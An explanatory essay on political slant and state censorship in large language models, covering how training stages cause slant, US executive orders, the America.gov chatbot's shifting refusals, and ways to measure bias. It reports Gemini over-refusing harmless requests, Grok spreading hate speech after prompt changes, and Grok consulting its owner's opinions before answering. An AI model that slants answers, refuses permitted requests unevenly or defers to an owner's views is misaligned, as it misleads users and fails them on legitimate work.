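# Ideological bias and government-imposed censorship in AI models

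## What do ideological bias and censorship mean in an AI model?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce written answers to written requests. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok run on LLMs, and governments now use these models to draft documents, summarise reports and answer the public. This use has raised concerns about slant and government-imposed censorship. Slant is a systematic tilt of a model's outputs toward one political or ideological side, whether or not anyone intended it. Government-imposed censorship is the suppression or alteration of a model's outputs because a state requires it or presses for it. The two overlap when a state demands a slant, but a company can also build a partisan chatbot without any official's involvement, and a government can block a model from answering questions on a subject without helping any party.

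### How a model produces an answer

Training starts with text such as web pages, books and computer code. The developer splits this text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and has the model predict each token from the ones before it. After each batch of predictions, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to slightly raise the probability the model gives to the tokens that actually came next. Over trillions of tokens, the model learns grammar and many facts. It also learns patterns in its sources, including which events they cover at length and which words they use for a disputed policy.

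After pretraining, a model can continue text but does not reliably answer questions. Post-training turns it into an assistant. Developers first train it on examples of good answers. They then ask people to choose between pairs of answers, and use those choices to train a second model, the reward model, to score answers. Finally, they adjust the LLM until its answers score well. Some developers also have other models rate answers against written principles. Much of the model's manner comes from post-training, including its tone, which requests it declines, and whether it takes a side when people disagree.

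An operator who deploys the model can add three more layers. The first is a system prompt, which gives standing instructions before the user's text, such as "answer only questions about federal services". The second is retrieval, in which software searches a chosen set of documents and adds the relevant passages to the model's input before it answers. The third is an output filter, usually a separate program, which checks the draft answer and may block or replace it. The operator can change any of these in minutes without retraining anything, and users normally see none of them. The software also picks each token partly at random, so the same question can get different answers on different tries.

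Hickok (2026), in *White House Takes Aim at Biased AI in Government, Leaves Key Gaps*, mainly emphasises the first stage, arguing that a model that learns mostly from politically polarised sources will give polarised answers. This is a fair account of raw training, but Hickok also describes LLMs as simply reflecting the language patterns in their training data. That description fits current products poorly, because post-training, instructions and retrieved documents also shape what they write. Someone who gets a slanted answer usually cannot tell which stage the slant came from. The White House acknowledged in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, reproduced in the policy archive AGORA as AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), that even specialists, who understand in general terms how LLMs work, often cannot explain a particular answer.

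Federal agencies already rely on these systems for varied work. They reported 2,133 uses of AI of all kinds at the start of 2025, a count that Hickok notes leaves out the military and the intelligence services. The Food and Drug Administration reportedly uses an LLM to help review clinical protocols and to pick out priorities for inspection. The Defense Department runs a platform called GenAI.mil, which includes Grok and which more than 3 million military and civilian personnel use. Since September 29, 2026, members of the public have been able to put questions to America.gov, a government chatbot that helps people replace a Social Security card, register to vote or compare Medicare plans, as Scribner (2026), in *Everything to know about America.gov, Trump's new AI website*, describes. (Recent federal documents may call all of this "SI". President Trump ordered agencies in September 2026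 to write "superintelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", though Giella (2026), in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*, found some still using the old term.)

### The forms slant takes

One policy question is enough to show the different forms: should Congress raise the federal minimum wage?

The plainest form of bias is a false statement. A model might write that no economist has ever found job losses from a higher minimum wage, which anyone can check against the published research. Selective facts or framing are harder to catch because every sentence may be true. For example, a model might give the number of workers who would get a raise, leave out the estimates of lost jobs, and call the proposal "a living wage" where an opponent would call it "a wage mandate".

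Unequal refusal concerns requests more than facts. A model refuses when it declines to answer or to carry out a request. Its refusals are slanted if it writes a speech in favour of the increase but declines to write one against it. A user who asks for only one of the speeches cannot detect the slant.

Omission is leaving a whole argument, event or group out of an answer. Suppose an official asks for a summary of the public comments on a proposed wage rule, and the summary leaves out the small employers who wrote in. The official would have to read the comments to notice, which is the work the summary was meant to save. The line between omission and selective facts is blurry, because leaving out one side differs mostly in degree from leaving out one estimate. For a government office, omission is probably the form to worry about most, because so much of its work is condensing documents that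 nobody will reread.

An answer that favors one political side is not necessarily biased. When the evidence on a factual question supports one party's position, an accurate answer will please that party more than the other. A model that refuses to discuss a subject at all, regardless of who asks or which side they take, is not biased in the ordinary sense, but it may still be censored if a government required the refusal.

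The US government's chatbot on America.gov produced a case of this kind within a day of its launch. On the first day, it answered a question about whether there had been widespread voter fraud in 2020 by saying that official assessments "did not find fraud at a scale that changed the outcome". A day later, it answered the same question by saying that it did not provide "political commentary or analysis of past elections". *US government's new AI chatbot pulls back from debunking Trump* (The Straits Times, 2026), an AFP report, quotes both answers. *Trump's new AI website America.gov said Biden won 2020* (Weissert, 2026) reported that the early answers had also contradicted Trump on climate change and term limits. *Ask Trump's AI chatbot who won in 2020* (Lotz, 2026) reported that some users got answers while others got refusals. A new instruction spreading across the site could explain this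 mixture, but so could ordinary randomness or small differences in wording.

Who caused the change remains uncertain. The headline on Weissert's article attributes it to the White House, but AFP called it unclear whether officials had altered the settings, and the White House said only that the site would "continue to be updated". Scribner notes that the site's published policy rules out "campaign or party information", so an existing instruction may have played some part. AFP's caution seems right on this evidence. The chatbot went on contradicting Trump's claim about record inflation under Joe Biden, which makes a general order to protect the president less likely. But who won an election is a matter of record, hardly "commentary", and the refusals replaced answers that Democratic lawmakers had been sharing.

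### Who can be the author

America.gov runs on Gemini, a model from Google, and Grok, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI. A White House team called the National Design Studio built the site, and the General Services Administration (GSA), the agency that handles much federal purchasing, operates it, according to Scribner. Each of these four organizations could have introduced a slant at a different point.

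A developer controls a model's training text, post-training and default instructions, so its choices reach every customer. An agency, or a reseller that packages the model for it, can add its own system prompt, choose the documents for retrieval and set filters. The same model can therefore behave differently on political topics in two offices. The choice of documents matters a good deal on America.gov, because the site promises that every answer comes from official government websites. If officials edit a page, they can change the answer without changing the model.

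Governments can also act from outside a company, through law, contract terms or informal pressure. They have these means over developers in their own territory, so people who use a foreign model may be subject to any restrictions a foreign government has imposed on it. The White House told the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, in the AGORA text of the Action Plan, to test leading Chinese models for censorship and for agreement with Communist Party talking points.

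America.gov is hard to place in these categories because the home government is also the operator. Agencies have always decided what their own websites discuss. If the White House ordered the refusals, it changed what one official site would discuss, and people could still get an answer to the same question from Gemini or Grok elsewhere. Pressure on Google or xAI to alter the model itself would also affect private users who never chose to consult the government.

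Whether a bias is intentional is a separate question from who caused it. A developer may instruct a model to favour a cause, or may end up with a slanted model because its sources leaned one way or the people who rated answers shared an outlook. Some cases fall in between. A company may discover an accidental tilt and leave it alone, or pursue one aim and get an unwanted side effect, as happened when Google's Gemini drew historically inaccurate pictures in an effort at diversity. A slanted answer is no better for the reader if the slant was accidental, but rules often depend on intent. Trump's Executive Order 14319 of July 2025, published in the Federal Register as *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), required that developers selling to agencies not "intentionally encode" partisan or ideological judgments, except those that the user asks for or can readily see. A model's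 answers alone will seldom prove intent, since even its builders often cannot explain a given output, so an agency will probably need instructions, rating guidelines or internal messages.

### Two meanings of "bias"

Long before politicians complained of partisan chatbots, researchers and regulators used "bias" to mean that a system treats some groups of people worse than others. A program that screens loan applications is biased in this way if it turns down qualified applicants from one ethnic group more often than equally qualified applicants from another. An auditor looks for this kind of bias by comparing outcomes across people, and for ideological slant by comparing how a model treats opposing positions. A system can fail either test and pass the other. The loan program may have no political content, and a chatbot that praises one party to everyone treats all its users alike.

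US policy began with the older meaning. Executive Order 13960, which Trump signed in December 2020, near the end of his first term, under the title *Promoting the Use of Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence in the Federal Government*, gave civilian agencies nine principles for designing, buying and using AI. It required agencies to keep their systems accurate, secure, understandable and open to monitoring, to respect civil rights and civil liberties, and to list their uses of AI every year. It does not address ideological bias. The order's practical effect came slowly. According to Hickok, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that directs agency management, missed a June 2021 deadline for guidance and issued its first only in 2024.

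The *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) is a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, published by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a US federal laboratory that writes technical standards. It warns that AI without proper controls can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes for individuals and communities", and it lists fairness, with "harmful biases managed", as one characteristic of a trustworthy system.

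The newer meaning entered federal policy on January 23, 2025, three days into Trump's second term. In Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2025), Trump called for AI systems "free from ideological bias or engineered social agendas". The order defines neither phrase. Trump had already revoked President Biden's main AI order, Executive Order 14110 of 2023. He now told officials to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order, and gave OMB 60 days to revise its 2024 guidance and his advisers 180 days to write an action plan. Fortune (2025) observed that the new order did not name the existing policies that were supposedly holding AI back, which the review was meant to find.

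They delivered the plan on July 23, 2025. In AGORA's copy, a section on free speech and American values directs NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion (DEI) from its framework. It also calls for new purchasing guidelines so that the government contracts only with developers of leading LLMs who ensure that their systems are "objective and free from top-down ideological bias". The term "top-down" points to slant that a developer imposes and leaves out slant that a model absorbs from its training text.

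CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, pointed out that the framework does not specifically mention misinformation, so the instruction to NIST was partly misdirected. In August 2026 NIST's website still listed the revision as in progress. Aaron Klein and Jude Poirier, writing for Brookings, a Washington think tank, called freedom from ideological bias a laudable goal. But they objected more broadly that AI runs on data gathered over decades, and that the plan does little about the use of AI in deciding who gets credit. Their objection concerns bias in the older sense, which removing a developer's political agenda would not fix.

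The two meanings conflict in Executive Order 14319, which Trump signed on the day the plan appeared. In it, he called DEI one of the most destructive ideologies in AI. The definition of DEI in the Federal Register includes "manipulation of racial or sexual representation in model outputs" and concepts such as unconscious bias and systemic racism. Discrimination researchers use those concepts to explain how unfair outcomes arise without anyone intending them. Suppose a model asked to invent short biographies of surgeons makes nearly all of them men, and the developer trains it to vary their gender. A reader of the NIST framework could call this managing a harmful bias, while an official applying the order could call it manipulation of representation.

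The order and the NIST framework do not always conflict. The order's definition of DEI also includes "discrimination on the basis of race or sex", so a model that graded benefit applications differently by race would be objectionable under both. The hard cases are corrections like the one to the surgeons, where a developer changes how groups appear in the output. In those cases, a company selling to the government has a practical reason to put the order first, because the order's conditions go into federal contracts and the NIST framework is voluntary.

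## How does a political slant get into a model?

Developers draw on much of the same public web text, yet their models differ politically. In *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024) asked 19 models to describe 3,991 political figures in up to six languages. In a fresh conversation, each model then read its own description and rated how favourably the writer seemed to view the person, on a five-point scale. This is closer to ordinary use than a questionnaire, because the models weren't asked for their own political opinions. American models answering in English described Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists more favourably than Chinese models answering in Chinese did. The Chinese models described Soviet, North Korean and Chinese leaders more favourably. Among the American models, Google's Gemini favoured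 figures associated with inclusion and sustainability, while xAI's Grok favoured figures associated with national sovereignty and economic self-reliance.

The title of Buyl and colleagues' study claims somewhat more than the study can support. They found that Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled xAI's and that Meta's resembled Google's, which does not obviously match the companies' politics. They also did not try to identify causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they build their models. A difference between two companies' models could come from different training text, different raters or a single line of instructions. To find out which, researchers have to compare versions of one model that differ at a single stage, or obtain the training data.

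### Training text

A developer decides which websites, books and archives to collect, what to throw out as spam or abuse, and how much weight to give the rest. These choices affect how often each side's arguments appear in the training data, even if nobody had politics in mind. If "raising the minimum wage would" is followed by "lift families out of poverty" more often than by "cost jobs", training makes the first ending more probable. State-controlled media in the training data can influence a model in the same way.

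An early experiment showed that training text alone can give a model a political slant. In *From Pretraining Data to Language Models to Downstream Tasks*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2023) continued training copies of two small models, RoBERTa and GPT-2, each on one of six text collections of about the same size. Each collection held left, centre or right material from either news sites or Reddit. The researchers scored each copy on the political compass test, which uses 62 statements to produce a social and an economic score between −10 and 10. The models generally moved left after training on left-leaning text and right after training on right-leaning text. In the largest shift, RoBERTa's social score went from 2.97, on the conservative side, to −3.03 after training on left-leaning Reddit posts.

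Most of the shifts were much smaller. Reddit text changed RoBERTa's social score by 1.60 on average and news text by only 0.64, so a moderate amount of training on partisan text did not easily undo what the model had already learned. Feng and colleagues also turned the RoBERTa copies into detectors of hate speech and misinformation. Overall accuracy stayed about the same, but the detectors treated material differently depending on which group it targeted or which outlet it came from. A slant could therefore affect an agency that uses a model only to sort documents and never asks it a political question.

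Feng and colleagues deliberately chose partisan text. *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* (Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2025) examined the data developers actually use, by sampling the published training data of three open models, OLMo 3, Falcon 2 and Pythia. Two other LLMs labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. Only about 5% of the pretraining documents had a clear political leaning, but among those, left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by a factor of 1.66 to 2.55. The labelling missed more left-leaning documents than right-leaning ones, so the true imbalance may be larger.

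The researchers then compared the data with the models' behaviour. They put 239 statements from European voting-advice websites to each model, in many wordings, and worked out its average stance on eight issues such as migration and the welfare state. The models' stances closely tracked the balance of opinion in their training text, with an average correlation of 0.88, where 1 would be a perfect match. Ceron and colleagues call this only an association. The comparison covers just eight issues, and the different pretraining collections lean the same way so consistently that a model would probably match a collection it had never seen. The 2023 experiment is stronger evidence that training text causes the slant, but it used models that are tiny by current standards.

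Research on social bias, meaning unfairness between groups of people, also points to pretraining. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) tracked social biases across more than 780 saved versions of models, including models built with 25 different recipes for the pretraining data. The biases emerged very early in pretraining and stayed largely stable afterwards. Political slant may develop differently, since positions on issues such as taxes are not the same as stereotypes about groups of people.

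### Post-training examples

A model learns how to answer political questions partly from the sample conversations used at the start of post-training, including whether to take a side, which objections to mention and when to decline. These conversations contain far less text than the pretraining data, so a few thousand political examples can have a large effect on the model's answers.

Ceron and colleagues could examine every training stage for only one of their three models, OLMo 3. Left-leaning documents outnumbered right-leaning ones by 6.28 to 1 in its sample conversations, compared with 1.77 to 1 in its main pretraining text, but politics made up a smaller share of the conversations than of the pretraining text. Post-training changed the strength of the model's stances but not their direction, which suggests that it reinforced an existing slant.

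Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about slant toward countries. They compared seven pairs of open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Each pair was a base model, which had only been through pretraining, and the chat model that the same company had made from it. The models read short accounts of clashes between two countries, such as one shooting down the other's military aircraft, and chose which side had acted more justifiably. The researchers swapped the countries' roles and order, and also asked which side had acted less justifiably. Their main results use only the 31 of 79 scenarios in which reversing the question usually reversed the preference.

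The clearest result came from Qwen 2.5, made by the Chinese company Alibaba. Its base model was pretrained mainly on Chinese-language data but was close to neutral on China, scoring −0.15 on a scale where zero means no preference. This contradicts the simplest version of the training-text explanation, in which a model trained mostly on Chinese text would favour China. The chat model scored +2.91, or odds of about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Six of the seven pairs of base and chat models shifted in the direction expected from the developer's home country, including the three Western models, which moved against China.

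The general pattern is less well supported than the Qwen result. If each shift were a coin toss, a split at least as lopsided as six to one would happen about one time in eight, although a test that also used the size of the shifts gave stronger support. Qwen was the only chat model to end up clearly pro-China. Bladon and Bent acknowledge that a base model may have a leaning that a forced choice between two letters does not reveal. Despite the paper's title, they did not study the people who wrote the examples or rated the answers, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of different parts of post-training.

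The training stage that matters most probably depends on the subject, so these findings conflict less than they appear to. Opinions on welfare and the environment are common in ordinary web text, and a model can pick up a leaning from them before developers train it to converse. The question of which country to blame for a border incident is narrower, and a company could change a model's answers to it with relatively few examples.

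### Human ratings and reward models

A simple calculation shows that a small preference among the people who rate answers can become a large slant once the developer trains the LLM to score well with the reward model.

Suppose a model answers the minimum-wage question in one of two ways, supporting the increase half the time and opposing it the other half. Raters prefer the answer supporting it 55% of the time. Under the usual rule for training reward models, the gap between the two answers' scores is the natural logarithm of the odds that raters prefer one to the other. Here that is ln(0.55/0.45), or about 0.20.

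The developer wants high scores but does not want the model to drift too far from its starting point, where it writes fluent and varied text. Training therefore subtracts a penalty for drifting, and the number β sets the strength of the penalty. The best possible trade-off has a known solution:

new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) ÷ Z

Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) states the same result, but its β multiplies the reward, so it is the inverse of the β here.

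With β = 1, the model gives the two answers 55% and 45% of the time, the same split as among the raters. With β = 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4, and the split is roughly 88 to 12. At β = 0.05 it is 98 to 2. The raters' opinions are the same in all three cases. An engineer who lowered β to get more helpful answers could, without thinking about politics, turn a slim majority among the raters into near-unanimity in the model's answers.

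The example assumes that the reward model has learned the raters' preferences exactly, that training reaches the best trade-off, and that the two answers differ only in their politics. Real training usually stops short of the optimum, and a difference in clarity or accuracy can easily outweigh a gap of 0.20. Raters may also prefer a third answer that sets out both sides. The result also depends on the model's starting point. If it had initially given the favoured answer only 30% of the time, training with β = 0.1 would raise that to about 76%.

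Which answer a 55% majority of raters prefers depends on who the raters are. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) compared the answers of nine models from OpenAI and AI21 Labs with those of 60 groups of Americans on 1,498 questions from Pew Research Center surveys. The base models' answers were closest to those of people with lower incomes and moderate politics. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback tended to match liberal, well-educated and wealthy people best. That roughly fits the raters OpenAI had described in a paper on its method, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost nobody over 65.

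The match with conservatives worsened more than the match with liberals. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.772 with very conservative people and 0.774 with liberals. The later text-davinci-003, trained on human feedback, scored 0.661 and 0.721. Both scores fell partly because the later model typically put more than 99% of its probability on a single answer, while people in any group disagree with one another. The β calculation would predict this kind of sharpening. Santurkar and colleagues caution that the raters behind OpenAI's commercial models are not public. Human feedback does not always have this effect, since AI21's feedback-trained model behaved much like its base models.

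Reward models can also acquire a political slant even when nobody rates political opinions to train them. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) trained reward models of three sizes on four sets of true and false statements, such as science facts and claims from Wikipedia. They then used the models to score 13,855 pairs of left-leaning and right-leaning statements on the same topics. The left-leaning statements scored higher on average in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and dataset, and the gap was usually wider in larger models.

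The cause remains unclear. Political content made up at most about 2% of each of the four datasets, and the researchers removed what they found before training. They also tested whether true statements shared a style with left-leaning ones, and found support for this in only one dataset. The lean also varied by topic, with the reward models favouring the left on labour unions and the right on taxation and the death penalty. Another LLM, GPT-3.5, wrote the political statements, so some of the difference may come from how it phrased each side. Still, developers evidently cannot assume that training only for accuracy will produce a politically neutral model.

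Part of the explanation may be that a reward model is itself an LLM with extra training, so it starts with what it learned earlier. Christian and colleagues examined ten open reward models built on either Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma. They had each one score every word in its vocabulary as a one-word answer to what the greatest thing ever is. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same human preferences, the Llama version scored "Freedom" highest and the Gemma version scored "Love" highest. The same difference was present in the underlying models before any reward training, and it persisted when the researchers trained their own reward models on identical data. Neither word is partisan, but the result means that human ratings do not remove a leaning from pretraining. A company that builds on someone else's model may take on some of its values without knowing it.

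### Instructions, retrieved documents and filters

A system prompt can tilt an answer because every token of the answer depends on the operator's instructions as well as the user's question. For example, the instruction "Be sceptical of the mainstream media" makes the model less likely to mention some sources and more likely to reach some conclusions.

The best public test of this stage involves Grok. The Decoder's *New York Times says xAI systematically pushed Grok's answers* describes how the newspaper put 41 political questions from NORC, a research organisation at the University of Chicago, to Grok under successive versions of xAI's instructions. By July 11, 2025, xAI's updates had moved the answers to the right on more than half of the questions, mostly those about government and the economy. FlowingData (2025) adds that about a third of the answers, most of them on social issues such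 as abortion, had moved to the left. A version of Grok for businesses that runs without these instructions gave more neutral answers. Because the reporters switched the instructions themselves, this is better evidence about the cause than a comparison of different companies' models. The test also shows that a few lines of instructions steer a model imprecisely, since xAI is unlikely to have intended to move Grok left on abortion.

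Retrieved documents work in a similar way. When software adds a passage to the input, the model tends to repeat what the passage supports, so the choice of sources, the ranking of results and the search terms can all tilt an answer. In July 2025, users found that Grok 4 was looking up Elon Musk's opinions before answering political questions. The Decoder reported that in one case its written reasoning included the line "Searching for Elon Musk views on US immigration", and noted that Grok's official instructions did not include this step. According to xAI, when someone asked Grok what it thought, it reasoned that it had no opinion of its own but was a product of xAI, so it searched for the views of the company or Musk. Willison (2025) quotes this explanation and the instruction xAI added in response: "Responses must stem from your independent analysis".

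An output filter creates a slant if it blocks one side's claims more often than the other's, either by leaving them out or by refusing to answer. There is little public evidence about filters, because a user who gets a refusal cannot tell whether it came from a filter, an instruction or the model's training. The same is true of the refusals on America.gov. An instruction can also have the same effect as a filter. Platformer reported that in February 2025, an update to Grok's system prompt briefly blocked it from naming Elon Musk or Donald Trump as prominent spreaders of misinformation. xAI blamed an employee for the change.

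### Gemini's pictures of people

In February 2024, Google added a feature to its Gemini app that could create pictures of people, then switched it off within three weeks. Morris (2024) reported in *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch* that users had complained that it misrepresented the race of historical figures, and that critics including Musk had called the company "woke".

The next day, Google published its own account by a senior vice president, Raghavan (2024), in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. Google had adjusted the feature to show a range of people in response to requests such as one for football players, because its users live all over the world. But the adjustment "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", such as requests set in a particular historical period. The model had also become far more cautious than Google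 intended and refused some harmless requests, wrongly treating them as sensitive. Raghavan wrote that Google had not wanted Gemini to refuse to depict any particular group.

Raghavan's account is plausible, and it explains both the inaccurate pictures and the refusals. But he does not say whether "tuning" meant retraining the model, adding hidden instructions or rewriting users' requests before they reached the image generator. He also does not explain why testing before the launch did not catch the problem.

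### Grok's instructions in May and July 2025

Musk's xAI has had to explain several changes to Grok. On May 14, 2025, the version of Grok that replies to posts on X, Musk's social network, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. In a statement carried by IT-Online, xAI said that someone had made an unauthorised change to the system prompt that "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic". The company said this violated its policies. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reported that whoever made the change had bypassed the review process. xAI promised to publish its system prompts, to stop employees changing them without review, and to set up a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock.

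The July episode was worse and harder to explain. Musk had complained for weeks that Grok was "parroting legacy media". According to PolitiFact, xAI changed Grok's published instructions over the July 4 weekend, telling it to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims. Within days, Grok was praising Adolf Hitler on X and calling itself "MechaHitler".

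xAI's explanation pointed to a different change. Late on July 7, the company said, an update to software upstream of the Grok bot had activated some outdated instructions, which stayed live for 16 hours. NDTV quotes its statement that the cause was "independent of the underlying language model". xAI said that it had then run experiments on the wording to find the lines responsible. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and a third told it to reply like a human and keep things engaging. According to the statement, which Willison reproduces, these lines led Grok to set aside its core values in order to engage users, and to reinforce hate speech that was already in a thread.

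This account is unusually specific, and the mechanism makes sense, since a model told to match the tone of a hateful thread will tend to write something hateful. But only xAI could run the experiments, and the published instructions from the same weekend pushed in a similar direction. According to The Decoder's account of the Times investigation, xAI withdrew its permission for "politically incorrect" answers after the scandal and restored it on July 15. The withdrawal suggests that xAI was not sure the outdated lines were the whole cause, though it may only have been a precaution. Willison also noticed that the line about offending people was missing from xAI's published history of system prompts, so the public record was still incomplete in July, despite the company's promise of openness in May.

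### Intended and unintended slant

Under the intent test in the 2025 order on "woke" AI, an official could condemn Google's aim of varying the people in its pictures or treat the historical errors as a technical failure. The order's wording does not clearly settle which reading is correct.

Someone inside a company can also deliberately slant a model without the company's approval, as xAI says happened in May. Whether the company broke a rule about intent would then depend largely on whether it knew of the change, how quickly it acted and whether its controls should have prevented the change.

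Some slants look more deliberate than they are. Grok 4 looked up its owner's opinions before answering, although no published instruction told it to do so. xAI's explanation requires only that the model drew a conclusion from knowing who had made it. Someone who judged by the answers alone would probably have wrongly concluded that the slant was deliberate.

The strongest evidence of intent is that a model's answers changed after someone said they wanted them to. Here & Now's *Why Elon Musk's Grok chatbot sounds an awful lot like Musk himself* (2025) recounts that Musk said he would "fix that by morning" after Grok named misinformation as the greatest threat to Western civilization, and that the answer then changed to low fertility rates, one of his long-standing concerns. Together with the dated instructions and the Times's test, this makes it hard to call the rightward shift on economic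 questions an accident.

A slant is easiest to prove deliberate when it comes from a system prompt, because the instruction is in plain language and someone can run the model with and without it. Post-training leaves no such readable instruction. The shift in Qwen's answers about China was larger than most shifts researchers have measured at any stage, but nothing in the model's parameters shows whether Alibaba wanted it, tolerated it or never noticed. A developer could therefore hide a deliberate slant better in the training examples than in the system prompt.

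## How is slant measured, and what do tests of current models show?

Outsiders usually cannot inspect the training examples that may have caused a slant, so they have to judge a model by its answers. Researchers do this in four main ways: they give the model a political questionnaire, send it mirrored requests from opposing sides, have another model grade its answers to realistic questions, or ask people from both parties to rate those answers. These methods measure different behaviour, so a model can do well on one and badly on another.

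### Political questionnaires

The oldest method is to survey the model as if it were a person. The tester presents a statement such as "the government should raise the minimum wage", lists the permitted answers from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and turns the model's choices into a score. Feng and colleagues used this method in 2023 when they gave their small models the political compass test. The method takes few resources, and the tester can compare the model with people who answered the same questions.

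In ordinary conversation, a chatbot would often discuss both sides of such a statement or decline to choose, so testers add an instruction that forces it to pick an option. Paul Röttger and colleagues showed in 2024 that this distorts the results. Models gave substantively different answers when they could respond freely than when they were held to the multiple-choice format. Their answers also changed with the wording of the forcing instruction and with small paraphrases of the statement. A person with a settled opinion on the minimum wage would answer most of these versions the same way. A model's score therefore depends partly on which version the tester used.

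*Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) applied the political compass test to eight newer models from the Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 families in 14 languages, using 300 combinations of language, framing, instructions, answer format, option order and other features. Most models leaned left and libertarian on average, but their scores still changed significantly with the phrasing of the instructions, the language and the answer format. Averaging over many versions of the test gives a steadier estimate and shows how far off a single published score could be, but it doesn't make the test's forced choices any more like the requests people actually send.

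Questionnaires are still popular. For Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?*, researchers gave seven chatbots political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed much as politics in Washington shifted. A University of Copenhagen press release, *Researchers* (2026), describes a test of leading chatbots on statements from Danish quizzes that match voters with candidates. Its headline advises against using chatbots for political advice.

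*Uncovering Political Bias in Large Language Models using Parliamentary Voting Records* (Chen and Elderson Nosti, 2026) replaces quiz statements with matters that real parliaments have voted on. It compares the model's votes with each party's record, then places the model and the parties on the same two-dimensional map. A finding that a model votes most like a particular party is easier to interpret than a score of −3 on an economic scale. But the model still has to choose a side, which few users ask it to do.

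### Mirrored requests

A paired-prompt test compares how well a model helps each side of an issue, so the model does not need to state an opinion. The tester might ask for a persuasive essay in favour of raising the minimum wage and then, in a separate conversation, for one against it. The model has treated the two sides unequally if one essay is detailed and the other is thin, or if it refuses to write one of them.

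The largest published test of this kind is in Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Anthropic, which makes Claude, wrote 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics. They covered nine types of task, including essays, stories, jokes and reviews of evidence. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then graded the answers on three measures:

- **Even-handedness:** whether both answers are helpful, with similar depth, engagement and evidence. Three full paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would get a low score.
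- **Opposing perspectives:** whether an answer acknowledges the other side through caveats or counterarguments.
- **Refusals:** whether the model declines to help.

Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%. Anthropic treats these four as about equal. GPT-5 scored 89% and Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 66%. Llama 4 refused most often, at 9%, compared with 5% for Opus 4.1 and 3% for Sonnet 4.5. Grok 4 almost never refused. Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers, Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, Grok 4 in 34% and Llama 4 in 31%.

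The comparison with GPT-5 is not quite fair, because Anthropic ran Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but ran GPT-5 and Gemini without one. Claude's system prompt included instructions to be even-handed, and Anthropic acknowledges that system prompts can appreciably change the results. GPT-5 may therefore have scored lower partly because it had no such instructions, although Gemini got the highest score without any.

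The even-handedness score also doesn't measure which side a model favors. Llama 4's 66% means only that it often treated the two sides unequally. The rates at which models mention opposing perspectives are even harder to interpret. Someone who asks for a persuasive essay may not want caveats, and a model that added them only to conservative essays would be slanted even if its overall rate looked good.

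Anthropic has repeated the test in its system cards, the reports it publishes when it releases models. It found that Claude Opus 4.8 was about as even-handed as Opus 4.7, but was more likely to mention opposing views and less likely to refuse. In the later card for Claude Sonnet 5, Sonnet 5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.8 scored within roughly a percentage point of one another on even-handedness. All three did better with extended thinking, in which the model reasons at length before it answers. Sonnet 5 refused 4.7% of requests, the lowest rate of the three, and offered opposing views almost twice as often as Sonnet 4.6.

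By then, Anthropic had slightly changed how it graded some answers, which also changed the older models' scores. It left Claude Fable 5 out of the comparison because it had not retested that model under the new grading. Scores from different system cards are therefore not strictly comparable. When several models score within a point of one another, the test is also little help to a buyer choosing between them.

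### How many pairs are enough?

Suppose an agency sends a model 100 pairs of mirrored requests, one conservative and one liberal in each pair. The model refuses 12 of the conservative requests and 4 of the liberal ones, and never refuses both requests in a pair. That three-to-one ratio looks like a clear slant.

In the other 84 pairs the model answered both requests, so those pairs cannot show which side it refuses more. The evidence comes down to 16 refusals. If the model had no slant, each of these would be equally likely to fall on either side, like a coin toss. The exact sign test works out how often 16 tosses would split at least as unevenly as 12 to 4, in either direction:

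p = 2 × (1,820 + 560 + 120 + 16 + 1) ÷ 65,536 ≈ 0.08

The numbers in brackets are the ways to get 12, 13, 14, 15 and 16 heads, and 65,536 is the number of possible sequences of 16 tosses. A model with no slant would produce a gap this large about one time in 13. Researchers usually want a p-value below 0.05, so these 100 pairs are not enough to establish whether the model is slanted, though the best estimate is still that it refuses conservatives three times as often.

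If the agency sends 300 pairs and the rates stay the same, there will be 36 refusals against 12. The p-value falls to about 0.0007, or one in 1,400, so chance is no longer a reasonable explanation.

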